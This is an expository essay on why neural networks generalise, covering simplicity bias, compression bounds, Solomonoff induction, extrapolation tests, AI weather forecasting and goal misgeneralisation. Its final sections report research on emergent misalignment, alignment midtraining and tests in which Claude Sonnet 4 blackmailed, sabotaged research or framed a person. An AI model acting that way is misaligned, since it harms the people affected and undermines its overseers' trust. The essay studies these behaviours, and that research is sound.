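Wilson generalises this into an explanation of deep learning. A learner can allow almost any rule, rather than a short list of candidates, provided that it has a soft preference for simple ones, meaning that it uses a complicated rule only when the data require it. For example, a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and heavier penalties on the higher powers fits a simple curve to simple data but can still match pure noise. In a comparison on three problems, a penalised polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵ did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same size, with both small and large training sets.

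There is evidence that neural networks favour simple functions even before training, although nobody wrote that preference into them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues randomly set the parameters of networks that compute yes-or-no functions of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so if every function were equally likely, even "always yes" would almost never turn up. Instead, the probability of a function was roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of its table of answers after compression by a standard algorithm, so simpler functions turned up more often.

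Very large models can fit everything and still generalise, probably because many different parameter settings compute the same simple function. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that when a wide network with random weights fits the data, it tends to compute something a much narrower network could also compute. Guessing parameters at random can therefore work. Wilson reports that when Chiang and colleagues did this until a network fitted its training data, the result generalised about as well as a network trained in the usual way. Guessing tables of answers until one fits, by contrast, is useless for predicting new cases. Guessing parameters is practical only for small problems, because a random network is less likely to fit a longer list of examples.

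### What compression can prove

Another kind of evidence comes from compressing trained networks. Before seeing any data, give each possible rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

(error on new cases) ≤ (error on training cases) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples. If a rule compresses to C bits, we can give it a weight of about 2^(−C), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69C.

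For 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the square root depends almost entirely on C. The small Inception network takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per parameter, so its margin is a useless 1,900 percentage points. If a network could be compressed to 8,000 bits without losing accuracy, the margin would be 24 points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed below roughly 166,000 bits, because it contains the labels, so its margin is at least 107 points. The formula therefore distinguishes a highly compressible network from one that has memorised random labels, which can't be done using capacity alone. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues used a refined version to show that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

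Sterkenburg and colleagues deny that such results justify a general preference for simple rules. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single rule to its accuracy on new cases. The compression bound holds for any choice of weights, including weights that favour rules most people would call complicated, and it is informative only if the rules that fit the data have high weight. The bound doesn't assume that the world is simple, so someone who has already trained and compressed a network can rely on it under the i.i.d. assumption. But it doesn't explain why networks trained on real pictures can be compressed this way when networks trained on random labels can't.

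They discuss several possible explanations. The world might be simple in general, though they find this hard to believe as a blanket claim. People might create simple patterns when they select and organise data. Or a particular kind of data might have a structure that suits networks. Batterman and Woodward argue this for photographs, where they find characteristic correlations at many scales. This last kind of explanation would have to be worked out again for each new field.

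There is fairly good evidence that networks favour simple functions, at least for small networks and common measures of simplicity, but this preference can't fully explain their success. Mingard and colleagues found it in fully connected networks, and networks of that general type got only about half of the CIFAR-10 pictures right. Convolutional networks did much better on the same data, so much of their success probably comes from a bias more specific to images.

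### When the simple rule is wrong

A learner that prefers simple rules can also choose the wrong one. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. The obvious rule, doubling, predicts 32 regions for six points, but the right answer is 31. The true rule is a fourth-degree polynomial, and a learner that strongly prefers short rules would make its first error at the sixth case.

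Neural networks' preference for simplicity also suits some tasks better than others. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues attribute much of this preference to the ReLU, the unit used in most networks, whose function has a single kink. Teney's group found the ReLU nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, including learning from tables of data. Shamir proved for certain models that if a perfect fit to noisy data is harmless on one learning problem, it must be harmful on some others.

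### Predicting with every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that takes the preference for simplicity to its limit. Solomonoff induction considers every program that a general-purpose computer could run to print a sequence of bits. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. As data arrive, the method discards the programs whose output doesn't match them and predicts the next bit from the outputs of the remaining programs, combined according to their weights. A program 30 bits shorter than another has 2³⁰ times its weight, or about a billion times, for as long as both match the data.

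Solomonoff induction limits how often its predictions can go wrong. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the true sequence. The program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and never loses it, so the method always assigns the actual data a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the data so far at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, therefore propose the method as a gold standard for prediction.

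No computer can carry it out, because some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can identify them all. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that this can't be avoided. For any computable method that gives a probability for the next bit, a computer can build a sequence by running the method at every step and then choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The method never learns to predict this sequence, so no computable method learns every computable pattern.

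Program length, like the length of any description, also depends on the language. An interpreter that translates between two programming languages may be 10,000 bits long, which easily outweighs a 30-bit advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that a suitable choice of language can produce any predictions for sequences of any given length.

### An information vantage point

To remedy this, they replace simplicity with accessibility. They give the computer access to all the information its user already has, which they call the user's information vantage point, and measure the length of programs that can look things up there. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a program with internet access can fetch it with one short command. Similarly, a program can call on any programming language it can download, so its user needn't choose one as the standard.

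This gives a reason to prefer the rule f(x) = x to the rival x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which also fits the examples at 4, 8 and 11. Someone could easily write a program that chooses f(x) = x after the first example, but a program could choose the rival before seeing all three only by luck, because the rival's formula contains all three inputs.

Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from a vantage point with any other predictor. Both lose −log₂ p bits whenever they gave probability p to what actually happened. Up to a constant that depends on the reference computer, the theorem is that

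The total loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds the total loss of the rival by at most the information about the data that the rival contains and the vantage point lacks.

Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a predictor that gives each side a probability of one half loses 1,000 bits, while a rival with all the results written into its code loses nothing. A second theorem states that a program r bits long can't generate more than about r bits of such information on average, even if it uses randomness. So nobody can invent a rival like this without getting the results from somewhere.

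Like Schurz's result about meta-induction, the theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative would do much better over the whole sequence, so the predictions may still be inaccurate. It also allows unlimited computing time, so a practical method can easily fall short of this guarantee.

Ebtekar and colleagues think that large models roughly approximate this ideal, but call the evidence preliminary. They cite the random-parameter experiments and results in which networks learn to imitate Solomonoff induction. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of randomly generated programs, and it learned to predict new sequences from the part it had seen. Goldblum and colleagues found that larger language models have a stronger tendency to generate simple sequences. These results don't show that a model trained on ordinary text gives weight to short programs in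 general. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference for functions that narrow networks can compute extends to all short programs.

Sterkenburg objects that calling a predictor an approximation of Solomonoff induction is almost uninformative, because for any computable predictor one can design a universal computer and a limit on running time that make the description true. An approximation also loses the ability to learn every computable pattern, the method's distinctive merit. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) presents this as a choice between an ideal that nobody can use and computable versions whose predictions don't always converge with one another.

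Sterkenburg also doubts that the original guarantee depends on simplicity. The proof needs every program to have some weight above zero. One can describe the same family of predictors without mentioning short programs, so the guarantee gives no independent support to Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are better.

The vantage point is a partial answer, because it ties the choice of language to information that a user has. It still leaves a constant that depends on the reference computer, and it doesn't make the claim about large models testable. To test that claim, someone would have to fix a language and a measure of length first and then check a model's predictions against them, as Mingard and colleagues did with a single compression algorithm.

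### Success within one distribution

All the image results here are for new pictures from the training distribution, and the compression bound holds only for such cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that participants in the debate over large networks take the i.i.d. assumption for granted. Explaining why a network generalises within its training distribution therefore doesn't show that it will generalise outside it. Two networks can have the same test score and be equally compressible, yet classify pictures from another source differently.

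Solomonoff induction doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption, but it too can fail when conditions change. Suppose it is considering only two programs. One always prints 1. The other prints 1 for the first million cases and 0 from then on, and is 30 bits longer, which makes it about a billion times less probable at the start. Both programs predict the first million cases correctly, so those cases don't change the ratio. If the second program is true, the method will still be almost certain of a 1 when the change comes. It will be wrong once, discard the first program and be right afterwards. A trained network whose parameters no longer change can't recover this way, and could repeat the mistake on every later case.

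## Experiments that withhold part of the data

Researchers can find out what a network does outside its training distribution by leaving a region out of the training data and testing the network there. These experiments measure the network's reliability, and only for the kind of region left out.

### A network that continues in a straight line

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ordinary networks on functions such as x² over a limited range and examined their predictions outside it. Just outside that range, the predictions became nearly straight lines in every direction from the origin, and a straight line always accounted for more than 99% of their variation.

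This comes from the ReLU. Each unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of its kink and a sloped line on the other. A network has finitely many kinks, so beyond the last one its output is a sum of straight lines, which is itself a straight line. If few kinks lie far outside the data, the output is already nearly straight there. Xu and colleagues also proved how soon the output straightens for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, and they found the same pattern in experiments at other depths and widths.

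Suppose a network has fitted x² between 0 and 3 and continues beyond 3 in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 6. It will predict 15 at x = 4, where the right answer is 16, and 51 at x = 10, where it is 100. The network's inductive bias produces a curve that is nearly right close to the data and badly wrong further away.

The same bias helps when the true function is linear, provided that the training examples cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training, or when some inputs always had the same sign. Xu and colleagues compare such training data to a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

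### Building in the structure of the task

How a network extrapolates depends on the function its units compute. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer version didn't, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks to find the length of the shortest path between two points in a graph, such as two towns in a road network. A standard algorithm does this by repeating one step,

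d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_(k−1)(v) + w(v, u)],

where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. A graph neural network has a similar form, since it repeatedly computes a value for each point from the values of its neighbours. If its designers make it take the minimum over neighbours, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. If it takes a sum instead, which is more common, the trained part has to imitate the minimum, which is not linear. This choice made much less difference within the training range, but outside it the networks with the minimum were far more accurate, including on graphs larger than any in training.

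Changing the inputs can have the same effect. A network that predicts how bodies move under gravity normally receives their masses, positions and velocities. For each pair of bodies, Xu and colleagues added the mass of one times its displacement from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This number can be calculated from the other inputs, but adding it improved the network's predictions for masses and distances that were not in its training data, because the function it still had to learn was nearly linear.

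So a fitted function can be accurate well outside its data. But people supplied the minimum and the inverse-square law, much as Gauss supplied the ellipse for Ceres. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right structure takes expert knowledge or an extensive search. Their results don't show whether a general-purpose network would find such structure by itself.

### New proportions and new structures

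In their April 2026 study, Voigt and colleagues had transformers, the type of network behind language models, write small programs. The researchers listed about 7 million arithmetic formulas built from one input x, the four basic operations, and functions such as sine and logarithm, with at most six operations each. The network received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a formula that reproduced all of them. The researchers measured the distance between formulas both in structure (how they are put together) and in behaviour (the shapes of their graphs).

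One experiment changed only the proportions of the formulas in the training data. Any of the formulas could appear, but one sample of a million favoured varied structure, another favoured varied behaviour, and a third favoured both. The table gives the share of new problems that each network solved at the first attempt.

| Variety in the training sample | Tested on variety of structure | Tested on variety of behaviour | Tested on variety of both |
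|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 18.4% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Behaviour | 10.6% | 30.5% | 9.9% |
| Both | 19.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |

The network trained for variety of behaviour did best on its own kind of test and worst on the others. The paper reports that diverse training raised out-of-distribution success from about 10% to 19%, where the 10% is this network's score. Compared with the network trained for variety of structure, diverse training raised success by only four to six percentage points.

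In the other experiment, Voigt and colleagues tested networks on formulas outside the support of the training data. They trained the networks on formulas from the central 80% of the space and tested them on the outlying 20%. When the outlying formulas were unusual in behaviour, the success rate stayed at 13.1%. When they were unusual in structure, it fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. The gap for structurally unusual formulas widened as the networks grew.

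Voigt and colleagues describe what the networks do as fuzzy retrieval, partly because the out-of-distribution problems the networks solved were closer to the training data than the ones they failed. This seems too strong. If the networks could only retrieve, they should have done worse on unfamiliar behaviour, and they didn't. They also solved 13% of the problems with unfamiliar structure at the first attempt. The two scores for structure come from different test formulas, so part of the gap may exist because outlying formulas are harder for any network to find.

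### Is written reasoning a mirage?

Those networks had to produce a formula directly. Language models usually do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), tested whether this helps outside the training distribution. They trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

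The models were right every time on combinations from the training data. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The models always wrote the reasoning correctly but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Other models, trained on the two operations in only one order, always gave the right answer when tested on the opposite order, but with incorrect written reasoning every time. The order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so the models could repeat the familiar steps and still get the right answer.

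The models quickly learned the missing combination when Zhao and colleagues trained them a little further on data in which it made up about 15 in every 100,000 examples. The researchers found similar patterns in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that they trained further on these tasks.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The experiment does show that fluent, correct-looking steps are poor evidence that the answer follows from them. It is less convincing evidence of a general limit on such reasoning, because the training data contained only two operations in three combinations, and a model can succeed on that data by learning each combination separately. Training on hundreds of operations in many combinations would more strongly favour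 learning each operation on its own.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the test error that grows with the distance between the two distributions, as the bound of Ben-David and colleagues does. If the distributions have no cases in common, the limit is larger than the greatest possible error, so the theorem is consistent with any test error from zero to the maximum.

### Longer problems than those in training

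Length is convenient to withhold because many rules apply to inputs of any length. Zhao and colleagues trained models on strings of four letters and found that they failed on strings of three or five, adding or dropping letters to produce the length they had seen. Underdetermination would lead one to expect this, because every training example had four letters, so "the answer has four letters" fit the data as well as the intended rule did.

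Transformers can do much better on longer problems when their training or design makes the general rule easier to learn. In 2024 Cho and colleagues gave digits with the same place value, such as the tens digits of both numbers in a sum, the same position label. Models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 200 digits. Their training data also included many different lengths, unlike the data in the experiment with strings of four letters. As with the shortest paths, people had built part of the task's structure into the network.

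Zhou and colleagues proposed a theory of when this kind of success occurs. As Voigt and colleagues summarise it, transformers generalise to longer inputs only if the rule that works at every length takes less capacity to represent than a shortcut tied to particular positions. When people add by hand, for example, they work from right to left, carrying as they go, and repeat the same small step for any number of digits. A transformer normally writes its answer from left to right, so before it writes the first digit of 4,999 + 5,001, it must already have computed whether a carry runs through all the other columns. If it writes the answer backwards instead, each digit depends only on the current column and the last carry. This makes the general rule much simpler for the network to represent, although the arithmetic is the same.

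This theory is more useful than a general claim that transformers can or can't extrapolate, because it gives a reason to expect success on some tasks and failure on others. It also fits the evidence that networks favour functions that are simple for them to represent.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) withheld real storms from a weather model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, a network that learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and can repeat this to forecast several days.

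They trained it on five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- all of the data;
- the data without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, which meant removing a quarter of all the examples;
- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with all of those cyclones kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in total, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In the ERA5 data, a Category 5 storm had a pressure below about 970 hectopascals (hPa). The training data without strong cyclones contained no pressures below 988 hPa in the tropics.

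The networks trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. Hurricane Lee, for instance, strengthened rapidly in 2023. Nearly all forecasts by the networks trained on the full data, or on the data with random removals, predicted that the storm's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started these networks from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. The comparison with random removals shows that the smaller amount of data didn't cause the failure.

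The failure was also hard to detect with ordinary tests. All these networks were about equally good at forecasting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones. Someone who checked only average accuracy would not have known that the intensity forecasts were useless for the most dangerous storms.

Results were much better when strong cyclones were missing from only one ocean. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also did far better in the Atlantic than those trained without any strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs include information about location, so a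 network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

The data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the networks. Differences between warm and cold air masses drive such storms, while tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. What the networks carried over from one ocean to another was apparently specific to tropical cyclones.

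It is less clear that they had learned the physics. Away from the surface, the winds of a real cyclone nearly balance the pressure difference that pulls air inwards. In the forecasts, this balance failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre. It failed about as badly in forecasts from the networks trained on all the data, which predicted intensity fairly well. A network can therefore be useful for predicting strong storms even if its forecasts violate a basic physical principle.

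### Records in one place and in the whole world

During Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024, 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres. The highest such value there in the training data of three AI weather models was 33 millimetres. Two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

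Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways this could have worked. A model could extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai, or it could "translocate", which means learning from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere. The training data contained many such storms from other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Their tests supported translocation, and they found no evidence of extrapolation. They did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms, which would have been very expensive, so this evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment.

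Whether an event is outside the training data thus depends on whether one compares it with local weather or with weather anywhere. This matters for studies of record-breaking weather, which usually define records locally. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 that broke the record for its location and month, including 162,751 heat records. AI models were generally better than the leading physics-based forecast on ordinary days, but worse on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were capped near the old extreme.

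In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in it give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 42 degrees and a 70% chance of 36. The best forecast by squared error is 37.8, so if the old record is 40, even a model with exactly the right probabilities won't predict a new record. A single run of a physics-based model follows one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes produce the 42.

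Wessel and colleagues therefore compared models that give probabilities by producing many forecasts. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast predicted land temperatures in 2022 better than the European physics-based system did, including record heat. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's share to a similar level, but its probabilities for records were still less accurate. The ranking was mixed when the researchers checked the forecasts against ERA5, but the AI models again did better when checked against 5,778 weather stations.

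Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to have the same trouble with records. For heat, this turned out to be wrong, at least in comparison with the physics-based system. But Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. A record temperature in London is ordinary in many other places, so a model may forecast it by translocation, applying what it learned from those places to London.

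Cyclone winds are a harder test. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities than the physics-based European system for the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds, which the European system forecast more accurately. This difference is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a storm's path depends largely on winds over a wide area, which are not rare. More suitable training data may help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of track, intensity and size had an advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. The database contains strong storms, so this result shows that the model can forecast rare events, but doesn't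 test it on a kind of event that was missing from training.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

In these experiments, networks did well on new cases when they had already learned both the parts and how they fit together. Voigt's networks could match unfamiliar graphs with familiar kinds of formula, and FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones to another ocean. Knowing the parts was not always enough. The models of Zhao and colleagues were trained on both letter operations and still failed on one combination of them. Varied training seems to matter because it makes learning the parts separately more useful than learning each combination.

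This explanation becomes circular, like the claim that models only interpolate on a manifold, if researchers decide only after a model succeeds that the case consisted of familiar parts. The cyclone experiment avoids this because the researchers chose what to remove before they trained the networks. The climate study *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) also fixed its regions in advance. It trained 336 climate emulators, learned models that imitate climate simulations, on data from one season and tested them on the others. Errors generally rose with the distance between the training and test data. The paper concludes that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training distribution, but we would also expect a gradual rise in error from a model that has learned the physics only approximately.

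Most of the networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Voigt's had two to eight layers and wrote no intermediate steps, and their success rose by roughly equal amounts each time the computing power was multiplied by the same factor. A large language model has been trained on far more operations, formats and lengths, so it may already have encountered combinations that would be new to a small model. It may also have learned general methods for recombining parts, which a model trained on two letter operations has little opportunity to do. Testing this in the same way would mean removing a subject from the training text and retraining the large model from scratch. Even for FourCastNet, a single training run took about a week on four processors.

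## Experiments in which the data fit two different rules

Researchers can train a network on examples where two rules agree and then test it where they disagree. This shows which of the two rules the network learned, whereas a failure on withheld cases alone would not. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the result depends on the network's inductive bias.

### The coin at the end of the level

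*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agents couldn't rely on memorising a sequence of moves. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so agents earned the same reward whether they followed the rule "get the coin" or the rule "go right".

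When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents still avoided the monsters but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that earned reward in training.

The agents might have been heading for the wall instead of following the rule "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The two components had learned different rules from the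 same levels, and neither rule was the intended one.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation helped further. Across that training set, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 0.2 of the 10 points per level on average, so a small penalty was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. Those agents could find coins anywhere, even where no training level had put one.

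A similar change was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner went there even when it was somewhere else. Agents continued to rely on location unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained first on the usual levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, and then on levels where the coin had been moved, with no information about reward. It learned to go for the coin. The agent could learn from the new levels that the coin and the right-hand end were separate, but not which one earned the reward, so its preference for the coin must have come from the design of the learning method.

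### Colour, shape and frowns

Image classifiers have the same problem when an object and its background always appear together. Xu and colleagues imagined a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. A rule about camels and a rule about sand would fit those photographs equally well. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that works only because of such a coincidence.

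Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe a classifier that Wu and Zhang created in 2016. It seemed to identify criminals from their portraits with high accuracy, but a rebuttal found that it was sorting people by whether they frowned. More portraits from the same source would not have exposed the mistake, because frowning and having a criminal record were correlated there.

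Deng and Varzi connect this to Goodman's grue and blame learning theory's preference for the simplest rule that fits. Simplicity probably matters, but what counts as simple depends on what the network can compute easily. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour may be easier for a network to use because one pixel is enough to detect it, while recognising a line requires comparing several.

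A rule can also be easier to learn because it gives more frequent feedback. In a third game, agents earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

### Narrow examples and broad rules

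Language models sometimes learn a much broader rule than their examples require. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) models on insecure computer code, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The same can happen with harmless data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later experiment in which models learned outdated names for birds and then answered as if they were living in the nineteenth century. The examples fit both a rule about bird names and the rule "write like someone from the nineteenth century".

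*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the model chooses the broad rule by using the examples as evidence about what sort of author would write them. The paper also describes a rival account, in which the adjustments that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

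The broad rule may be easier to learn. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) says Soligo and colleagues have shown this for misalignment. A model trained on the work of many authors doesn't need to learn a new character from a few thousand examples if it can use one it has already learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. This would be expected if earlier training helps to select the rule.

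Some of these results are fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment from models almost immediately. The researchers then found that this was largely due to the length of the responses. After correcting for length, they could again make the models alternate between good and bad behaviour. Their original data also fit two explanations, since either the content of the examples or their length could have caused the effect.

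### What earlier training decides

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested the influence of earlier training directly. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crews, or follow a charter under which each voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the least work, regardless of cost.

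The researchers trained one copy of a language model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples of the task, in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. Because these examples fit both rules, the earlier documents determined which rule each copy followed when the two conflicted. In new cases with such a conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time.

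Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The first model's charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. They conclude that the effect of the documents is brittle. But after this change the charter no longer fits all of the first model's examples, while maximising profit does, so a learner that tries to fit its data ought to switch. The earlier documents acted much like a prior probability, which matters most when the data fit both rules. The shift toward profit was larger than the shift toward the charter, perhaps because profit is a simpler rule than the charter, which requires several checks on each crew and then a series of tie-breakers.

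The documents had less influence on rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, all the examples followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never affected the outcome. Reading about the charter raised the model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to only 53%. The training method mattered too. When a smaller model learned the ambiguous task by reinforcement learning, without writing out its reasoning, it favored profit in a small majority of cases even after reading about the charter.

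OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found a similar limit in March 2026. One copy of a model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two copies still gave different answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On tasks where they acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

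### Teaching the reasons

Developers want to know which rule a model has learned because they can't show it good behaviour in every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this in the company's Claude models. In fictional tests that gave it the opportunity, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime 22% of the time on average.

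The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant always resisted temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The examples fit both the rule "act ethically" and the rule "refuse in stories of this kind".

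In another dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, and none of the examples were stories about tempted AIs. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. A rule about resisting temptation in stories would not help with writing such advice, so these examples favoured a more general rule.

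Changing the subject was not enough by itself. Claude had rewritten each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The quality of the reasoning therefore mattered a great deal, although Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

Anthropic researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This reduction lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike the effect in OpenAI's experiment. The later training may explain the difference, because Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI's included no safety training. But the documents also differed, so it isn't clear from these two experiments which factor was responsible.

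### Predicting a model from its tests

People who test a model have only a finite set of its answers, and more than one rule can fit those answers, just as more than one rule could fit the model's training data. If an agent had a perfect record on a million CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, that record would support the rules "go to the coin" and "go right" equally. It would not help anyone predict what the agent will do when the coin is moved.

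Conversation has the same limitation as a test. Baines and colleagues questioned two models that had read about the charter, one trained only on ambiguous examples and the other on a version of the data with 2% conflicting examples. Both knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. Someone who had only talked to them would have expected similar decisions, but one followed the charter in 90% of the conflicting cases and the other in 13%.

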